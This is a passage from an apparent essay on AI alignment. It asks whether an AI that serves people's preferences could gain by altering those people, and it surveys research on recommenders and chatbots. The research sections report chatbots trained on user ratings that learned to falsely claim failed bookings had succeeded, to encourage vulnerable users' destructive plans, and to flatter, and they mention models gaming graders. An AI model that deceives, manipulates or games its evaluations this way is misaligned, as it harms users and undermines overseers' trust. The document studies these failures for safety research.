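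The rule also needs a test for whether a copy has the right psychology, and conversation is a poor one. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a *simulation*, which produces the same outputs as a brain, from an *emulation*, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if a friend asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. An AI with an incentive to replace Ruth with something easier to satisfy could therefore build a convincing simulation with much less effort than an emulation.

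Even an emulation of Ruth's brain might not be Ruth. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" once it includes 90% of the neurons, so a model of a human brain could lack more than eight billion neurons and still qualify. They point out that meeting their minimum standard doesn't show that an emulation is accurate, and they leave aside whether personality would survive.

A rule based on species or genome settles what kind of being can belong, but it can't tell one person from another, since identical twins share nearly all their DNA. Ruth passes with any number of implants because electronics don't alter her genes. An upload fails because it has no cells. The designers would have to choose how much editing to allow for the gene-edited child. Excluding a child because doctors had corrected one dangerous mutation would be absurd, but a rule with no limit would admit anything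 with human ancestors. The rule also doesn't stop an AI from adding members who are easy to please, because the AI could encourage the birth of children with ordinary human genomes and raise them to be content with little.

Consent is the most flexible rule. If existing members decide by consensus, as Hibbard suggested, they could admit a gene-edited child routinely and decide about Ruth's upload after spending some time with it. But the same power would let them exclude people whose wishes they found inconvenient, and an AI could influence the vote. If a majority is enough, a bloc can also grow by admitting its own supporters. Suppose six members of a group of ten vote to admit five uploads that share their opinions. The bloc now has 11 votes out of 15, enough to carry a two-thirds vote that the original six would have lost. Requiring unanimity prevents this but lets one prejudiced member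 keep out the gene-edited child.

Deciding who can consent is already difficult with existing implants. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* discusses a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease whose stimulator left him in a manic state that drugs couldn't control. With the device on, his doctors judged him unable to give informed consent. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that he might have felt more like himself in that state and seen his life without stimulation as alien. The paper calls this speculative because Kraemer relied on her own interpretation of the case, not the patient's account. Every rule in the table except consent would keep this man in the group with the device on or off, but none of those rules determines which state's preferences should represent him.

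For adults, combining two rules seems better than using any single one. A fixed list of people could set the number of votes, and psychological continuity could determine who holds each vote. Births would still need a separate rule, and the combination doesn't settle who gets the vote when two beings have an equally good claim to the same name on the list.

### Counting copies

Uploading could turn one person into many. Suppose Ruth rates her life 0.5 and an AI makes uploads of her without harming her. The effect on the AI's score depends on how it combines Ruth's rating with those of her uploads.

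| Who exists | Sum of all ratings | Average of all ratings | Average over a fixed list naming only Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ruth at 0.5 and 1,000 uploads at 0.9 | 900.5 | About 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Ruth at 0.5 and 1,000 uploads at 0.1 | 100.5 | About 0.1 | 0.5 |

An AI that maximizes total satisfaction gains even from barely satisfied uploads, so it has a reason to fill every available computer with them. An AI that maximizes average satisfaction makes only uploads that are more satisfied than the average existing person. It also has a reason to get rid of Ruth, whose satisfaction of 0.5 keeps the average slightly below 0.9.

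The fixed list removes both gains because the total includes Ruth's rating but not her uploads' ratings, and the AI divides by the number of names on the list, however many uploads it makes. But this works only if the uploads aren't Ruth. Under psychological continuity, 1,001 beings can claim her place. If the AI fills that place with the average of their ratings, Ruth's entry rises from 0.5 to about 0.9 and the gain returns. On a list of 100 people who all rate their lives 0.5, copying one of them raises the overall average only to about 0.504, but the AI could then copy the other 99.

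The designers could count only the original Ruth's preferences for as long as she lives. That fails if uploading destroys her, because there may then be a thousand equally good copies with no original among them. The designers could instead keep Hibbard's rule and have Ruth as she was at launch rate the whole arrangement. The copies' contentment would then not count in the AI's favor unless Ruth at launch would have approved of making them.

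If the uploads are conscious, keeping them out of the score creates a moral problem, because the AI could overwork or delete a thousand people to give Ruth a quiet afternoon. Giving each of them a full vote is no better, since anyone with enough computing power could then outvote a city. The copies could share one vote, but if someone copied Ruth a thousand times without her permission, she would be left with about a thousandth of a say in her own affairs. It might be better to separate the two roles again, so that every upload has a claim to decent treatment but making more of them never adds votes.

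### Evolved-values learning

Designers could decide which changes to people's values count, instead of deciding who counts as the same person. A proposal called *evolved-values learning* takes this approach. It is meant for an AI that is far more capable than people and whose basic goal the designers may get only one chance to set. A sufficiently advanced implant might make someone care only about paperclips. An AI that followed people's values through any such change could end up serving beings with almost nothing in common with present-day humans.

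The proposal has four parts:

1. The AI learns what people value now and acts on that. If culture changes their values, it follows.
2. It gives little or no weight to values that come from damage, such as addiction, trauma or systematic lies.
3. If people's current values don't favor one plan over another, it breaks the tie by the instincts that evolution gave them. It prefers futures with little risk of extinction or mass death and with plenty of what people instinctively enjoy, such as happy children, kittens and gardens.
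4. It ignores changes in values made by gene editing or implants, unless the altered gene pool could survive in some natural environment with Stone Age tools about as well as an evolved species could. If the gene pool fails this test, the AI serves the values its people would have had with their evolved genes and no implants.

The ties in part 3 may be common, because a very persuasive AI could make either of two plans popular. People's current values then can't determine which plan it should choose, but it is much harder to talk people out of their instincts.

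The natural environment in part 4 can be somewhere other than the African savanna, so people adapted to northern forests, to life partly in the sea or to a habitable region of another planet could all pass. People who could live only on a heart-lung machine would fail. The reasoning is that anyone who can survive with stone tools can also survive with better ones, but not vice versa. Edits and implants that leave values alone raise no problem. For instance, a gene that lets adults digest milk helps farmers, does foragers almost no harm and doesn't change what anybody cares about.

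Supporters give three reasons for the survival test. Evolved values roughly track what a species needs to survive, while the values built into an implant are whatever its designer chose. The test also keeps people able to recover from a disaster that destroys their technology. And because many gene pools could pass, it doesn't tie humanity permanently to its present genes.

Part 4 removes the AI's reason to fit Tomas with an implant that makes him content. He stays in the group, but the AI goes on serving the Tomas who would have existed without the implant. The AI still follows cultural change, though, so it can gain by talking people into tastes that are easier to satisfy, as long as it does no obvious damage. It could also search the gene pools that pass the survival test for the one whose members are easiest to please. People content to lie still all day would starve and fail the test,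 but cheerful foragers who wanted only food and company might do very well.

### Two edits that would reduce violence

The proposal's main examples are an edit to remove psychopathy and an edit to end war. The psychopathy example assumes, for the sake of argument, that the condition is largely genetic and affects 2–4% of people. Most other people fear psychopaths and would be glad if the next generation had none. Many psychopaths see their lack of conscience as an advantage and would refuse treatment. They wouldn't want everyone to become like them either, because they do best when surrounded by trusting people. No compromise would satisfy both groups, so an AI that followed the majority would probably have doctors edit the relevant genes in infants, and in a couple of generations there would be no psychopaths left to object.

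Under evolved-values learning, this edit doesn't count. Psychopathy may be part of an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, a pattern of behavior that natural selection tends to maintain, in this case a mix of many cooperators and a few cheats. If so, psychopathy would spread again once it reappeared in a population without genetic testing, and the AI would still have to give weight to what the missing 2–4% would have wanted. For the change to count, the edit would also have to make everyone else better at detecting and excluding psychopaths, so that the trait could not return.

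The edit in the war example targets the human capacity to stop seeing an enemy group as human, which makes killing its members much easier. Removing that capacity altogether would fail the survival test, because groups that kept it would tend to win wars against groups that didn't. But suppose geneticists made the capacity depend on provocation, so that people could dehumanize only a group that had already dehumanized others. If everyone had this edit, the trigger would almost never occur. Edited people facing an unedited group would be only a little slower to prepare for war, and they might have the advantage of fighting less among themselves. If they could survive in the wild, the AI would accept their more peaceful values as human values.

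Both edits are meant to reduce violence, and most people would probably approve of both. The only reason the proposal treats them differently is that just one of the results could survive competition.

### Objections to the survival test

Critics can object that this is parochial. Living with stone tools is one stage in the history of one species, and they can ask why a forager's fondness for gardens should settle disagreements among people who have lived in space for a thousand years. Supporters can answer that instincts only break ties, and that they are the part of human values that differs least between cultures. That is a fair defense of part 3, but not of part 4, which overrides the sincere current values of anyone whose alterations fail the test. Supporters would also want to build the rule into the AI's permanent goal, which would prevent later generations from correcting it, just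 as a permanent snapshot would.

Using fitness as the test also looks arbitrary. A gene pool's survival is evidence that it can spread, but not that its values are good. An edit that made people kinder to strangers but worse at defending their food would fail, while one that made them more ruthless might pass. The disaster recovery argument doesn't require such a strict rule either. If people became gentler by taking a monthly pill, and civilization collapsed and the pills ran out, they would return to their evolved natures and could survive like anyone else. Their gentler values wouldn't endanger recovery, so that argument gives the AI no reason to ignore those values.

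The test would also be hard to apply. Somebody would have to predict how an edited population would fare over many generations without modern technology, and no acceptable experiment could check the prediction. The AI would probably make that prediction, even though some answers would leave it with people who are easier to satisfy.

The hardest objection to answer seems to be about people who chose their changes. Mantione and colleagues described a patient who loved Johnny Cash's music because of his stimulator. Taken literally, part 4 would have an AI disregard that love and play him whatever he would have liked without the stimulator. That would be a small injustice, but others could be larger. A man might choose an implant that ends his violent rages and, ten years later, see his calm as an achievement. The AI could perhaps classify the rages as an illness and ignore them, but that exception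 wouldn't cover someone who was healthy and wanted to become kinder.

Uploads would fare even worse, because they have no genes and can't forage. If an upload deliberately altered its code to care more about other people, the AI would keep serving the person it was before. A mind that began as software, such as the child of two uploads, would have no earlier self for the AI to consult. Supporters of the proposal intend much of this, because they think an exception for implants and software would again let the AI create paperclip lovers. They could exempt only changes that people freely chose, but the AI would then gain by influencing those choices.

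## Whether trained AI systems learn to change people

An AI may score higher by changing people, but it must first learn to do so. Researchers have looked for this behavior in simulations and have measured how chatbots affect real users. These studies all concern recommendations or conversation rather than physical alteration, so they are only indirect evidence about the kind of edit Nora's AI might make.

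Moving from persuasion to brain editing would take several more steps. Chatbot training mostly strengthens behavior that a system has already tried. A chatbot writes thousands of replies, some of which happen to flatter, and if users rate those highly, training makes flattery more common. No chatbot will discover brain editing this way. It would have to predict that an edit would raise its score without ever having tried one, and choose its plans based on such predictions. It would also need the equipment, or people willing to operate it, and an objective that covered a long enough period for the edit to raise its score. Evidence about persuasion can show whether training leads a system to exploit the influence it already has, but not whether these other conditions will hold.

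### A recommender that moved its users

In an early test, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained several recommender systems, programs that choose what appears in a news or video feed, on simulated users (*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*). Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and users engaged more with items closer to it. After each set of recommendations, users drifted toward tastes they expected the system to serve well. The researchers adapted this rule from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. Carroll's team also made users with certain tastes choose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

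One recommender maximized immediate engagement. Another maximized long-run engagement using reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to more reward. The long-run recommender drove users' tastes away from where they started and into one narrow region. The immediate-engagement recommender had the same effect, but it was much weaker.

The researchers then trained a third recommender with a penalty for changing people. Its objective added three ratings of whatever users chose: one by their current tastes (a following target), one by their initial tastes (a snapshot target), and one by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random (an approximate version of the natural-shifts objective).

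| Recommender | Rated by current tastes | Rated by initial tastes | Rated by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender had the most engaged users, but their choices had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. The penalty made that value positive but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, though a company that depends on advertising revenue might disagree.

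A real company can't see its users' tastes, only their clicks. The researchers therefore trained a model on simulated records of past choices to predict how tastes would change under a recommender that nobody had deployed yet. A penalized recommender trained against this model did almost as well as one trained on the simulated users themselves, with its three scores totaling 15.52 compared with 16.05. The model was less accurate about the unpenalized recommender trained in the same way, estimating a total of 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. It still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but a company using it could badly underestimate the difference between them.

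The experiment was designed so that a system trained by reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to change users. It therefore shows that ordinary training can teach a system to change users when doing so increases its reward and is easy to do. It doesn't show how often that happens with real people, whose tastes depend on much more than what a feed shows them.

### Chatbots trained for approval

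*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar test with chatbots. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful replies. Other language models played the users and rated its answers, and training made highly rated answers more likely. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges.

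Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. Some simulated users wanted to do something destructive, such as taking drugs, and liked being encouraged, so the chatbot learned to encourage them. Others asked it to book a trip, but the tool for doing so didn't work. These users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded or to suggest the trip was a bad idea. When users asked about politics, it learned to agree with even their most extreme opinions.

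In these three settings, the chatbot gained by pleasing or deceiving users, without needing to change what they wanted. The fourth setting is closer to Nora's case. Users were undecided about doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. In the simulation, those who went ahead enjoyed it and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. It gained from the state it left them in, as an AI with a following target would. The researchers acknowledge that the setup is unrealistic.

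Not everyone rewards bad advice, so in a further experiment Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable in this way. Short descriptions presented these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The trained chatbot encouraged the vulnerable users' destructive plans and gave everyone else sensible advice. It could still identify the vulnerable users when the descriptions didn't call them gullible. Training favored this split because no single way of talking would have earned the best ratings from both groups.

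The safeguards did not work reliably. One mixed examples of safe behavior into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the chatbot still encouraged harmful plans, though it scored better on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Those tests were already unreliable. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original model. Another safeguard used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of making them, which is harder to detect.

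The experiment used simulated users, who may be easier to exploit than real people. The researchers also tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was unstable and harm didn't increase much. Their results are therefore evidence of quick manipulation, not of manipulation that would lower scores for a year to raise them later. Larger models, from Google's Gemma 2 family, learned similar behavior.

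### Flattery, false beliefs and new preferences

A chatbot may flatter Alice without changing her. Misinforming her about burgers changes a belief, while persuading her that health hardly matters changes what she wants. Only a change in what people want would make them easier to satisfy in the way Nora's edit does, but flattery and false beliefs can lead to such a change.

Flattery is the best documented of the three. According to *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026), chatbots endorse users' views significantly more often than other people do. For example, when someone asks a Reddit forum whether they behaved badly, human commenters often say yes, while chatbots tend to reassure them. *Position* (2026) attributes this to training data that rewards affirmation, and notes that OpenAI had to withdraw updates that made its models overly flattering, so the problem also occurs outside simulations.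 But a flattering chatbot gains by matching opinions that people already have, so these cases don't show an AI benefiting from changed preferences.

Repeated agreement can also strengthen a false belief. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to study 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in one week of December 2025. It found a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Claude usually created this risk by confirming what the user already suspected, and rarely by inventing something outright. In 0.048% of conversations, the classifiers found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result.

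In another 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted, which they later regretted. The researchers found no conversation in which a user's value judgments had clearly become distorted, although many users asked Claude who was in the right and accepted its verdict. This is weak evidence that such distortion doesn't happen, because the method mainly detects it when users express regret in the same conversation, and people whose values had changed might not feel regret.

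Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first spent up to ten minutes discussing a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to support their thinking without recommending anything. The others read a fixed text written by AI. On a values questionnaire afterward, those who had chatted gave more weight to personal interests, especially achievement and power, than the readers did. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points, a small to medium effect, and it had almost vanished by the next task. This looks more like a temporary influence, such as hunger or mood, than a lasting change in values. It is still notable because nobody had asked the chatbots to push people in any direction.

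A chatbot that tries to change people's moral judgments can shift them for at least two weeks. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale, then discuss some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. The average rating for acts they had considered fairly mild rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. The average for more serious acts fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and then to 6.8. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, which suggests that they hadn't noticed its purpose.

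The sample was small, and only 26 people contributed to the upward result. The chatbot also pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. The researchers report additional analyses that rule out this explanation. Even if the effect is entirely real, it shows that a chatbot can change people's ratings when told to persuade them, but not that one trained to satisfy people would learn to do so by itself.

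### A month of conversation

Two longer trials measured whether people come to want more contact with AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of them, a 28-day trial run with OpenAI in which 981 people talked with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose an AI for discussing personal matters rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The researchers assigned topics at random. The share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among people assigned personal topics and from 24.9% to 34.4% among those who could talk about anything, but barely changed among those assigned impersonal topics.

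Part of this may be a change in what people believe about chatbots. In shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues found that five minutes with a supportive chatbot raised people's opinion of how much support it could give. That could lead people to choose a chatbot more often even if they want the same things from support as before. The trial also relied on what people said they would choose, and didn't track whom they turned to.

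The café explanation fits less well with the results of *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted the internal activity of a language model to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. More than 2,000 British adults each talked with one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Yet by the end, users of the warm versions scored about 6 points higher on intention to seek AI companionship in the future, and were sadder when conversations ended. A single conversation had no such effect on people's intentions a month later.

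About 23% of participants showed a pattern that the researchers associate with dependence, in which people want something more while liking it less. The warm versions did not measurably improve psychological health, and they made their users somewhat more inclined to think that AI systems really are conscious.

These people got less out of each conversation and wanted more of them, so they didn't become easier to satisfy. An AI would gain from this change if its objective counted how often people came back, but might lose if it counted how much they enjoyed each visit. An AI's incentives to change people therefore depend heavily on which of these its designers measure.

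The researchers in this trial set the level of warmth themselves, so the results don't show that training would produce it. But they also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer ones were warmer, by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. Kirk and colleagues suggest that developers may be relying too much on ratings of single conversations, where warmth is most appealing. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm version, only somewhat warmer than the typical 2025 model.

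### What users' ratings reward

Ratings from real users are more direct evidence of whether training would encourage harmful influence. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations that Claude's users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values received a lower share than average, probably because many of these users already regretted it. A chatbot trained directly on such ratings might therefore learn to avoid only the harms that users notice.

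Developers often train chatbots with a *preference model* rather than on raw ratings alone. This is a program that learns which replies people prefer and then scores the chatbot's answers during training. The researchers tested one on 360 invented prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over the user's judgment. The preference model scored up to 32 answers to each prompt, and the answers it scored highest took over the user's judgment about as often as the rest did. That is better than the thumbs-up data would suggest, but it also means that training with this preference model would do little to correct the problem.

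The share of rated conversations with such risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers don't know why. Claude, its users, or the kinds of conversations they choose to rate may have changed.

None of these studies trained an AI on real people's satisfaction and found that it learned to raise its score by changing what those people want. In the simulations, AIs learned to influence users in ways that raised the AIs' scores, but researchers had designed how those users would react. The human trials found changes in real people, but the chatbots' behavior had causes other than this kind of training.

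### Whether trained systems seek reward

The theory of influence incentives describes the plan that scores highest. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning do not generally aim at such plans, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. For example, rewarding a robot for picking up trash makes it better at recognizing trash, approaching it and putting it away. The robot need not care about the reward or even have a concept of it.

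A commenter on Demski's post about stable pointers to value made a similar objection, arguing that training shapes an AI's habits but doesn't make reward its goal. If so, an AI rewarded for serving Nora well might develop a habit of writing to publishers, but it would have no habit of editing brains, because it would never have edited one during training.

Demski replied that feedback can't penalize this failure. Most bad habits lead to complaints, which training can use to weaken those habits. But if an AI changes the people who give feedback and they like the result, their feedback strengthens the habit that changed them. The vulnerable users in Williams and colleagues' simulation illustrate part of this problem, since they gave a thumbs-up to replies that harmed them.

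The reply shows only that people would approve once an AI had changed them, so their feedback wouldn't stop it. It doesn't show that an AI would start changing people. Feedback may still discourage failed or half-finished attempts. Nora would be furious during the year of her edit, and an AI that learned from her ratings that year would learn not to edit anyone. Gradual persuasion gives people much less to complain about, so feedback is less likely to prevent it.

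The argument from habits is most convincing for training methods that only strengthen actions a system has already tried. A system that can predict the results of untried actions might work out that an edit would please Nora, much as a person can plan a bank robbery without ever having committed one. Defenders of the argument can answer that such a system still needs a goal to plan for, and that training might give it some goal other than reward. That seems right, but if the goal were for Nora to be pleased, the system could still have a reason to edit her, even if reward was not one of its goals.

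Observations of trained models don't settle whether they manipulate people deliberately. Williams and colleagues asked one of their manipulative chatbots to write out private reasoning before it replied. The chatbot almost always justified its advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and hardly ever showed a plainly harmful motive. This looks more like a habit that the chatbot rationalizes than a plan to get good ratings, although a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answers.

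However, current models sometimes game the tests that grade them. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* considers an AI that mostly wants to help, but whose "drive to score well" makes its safety research sloppy, and describes this as somewhat similar to the current situation. Such behavior fits the view that models seek reward, but it also fits the view that they habitually take shortcuts because shortcuts scored well in training. A more telling test would offer a model a way to raise its score that is unlike anything in its training, and check whether the model uses it.

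A chatbot with a habit of flattering people can do harm whether or not its goal is to win their approval, so the distinction between habit and goal may not matter much for persuasion. It matters far more for physical alteration, because no system could learn a habit of physically altering people until somebody had let it try.
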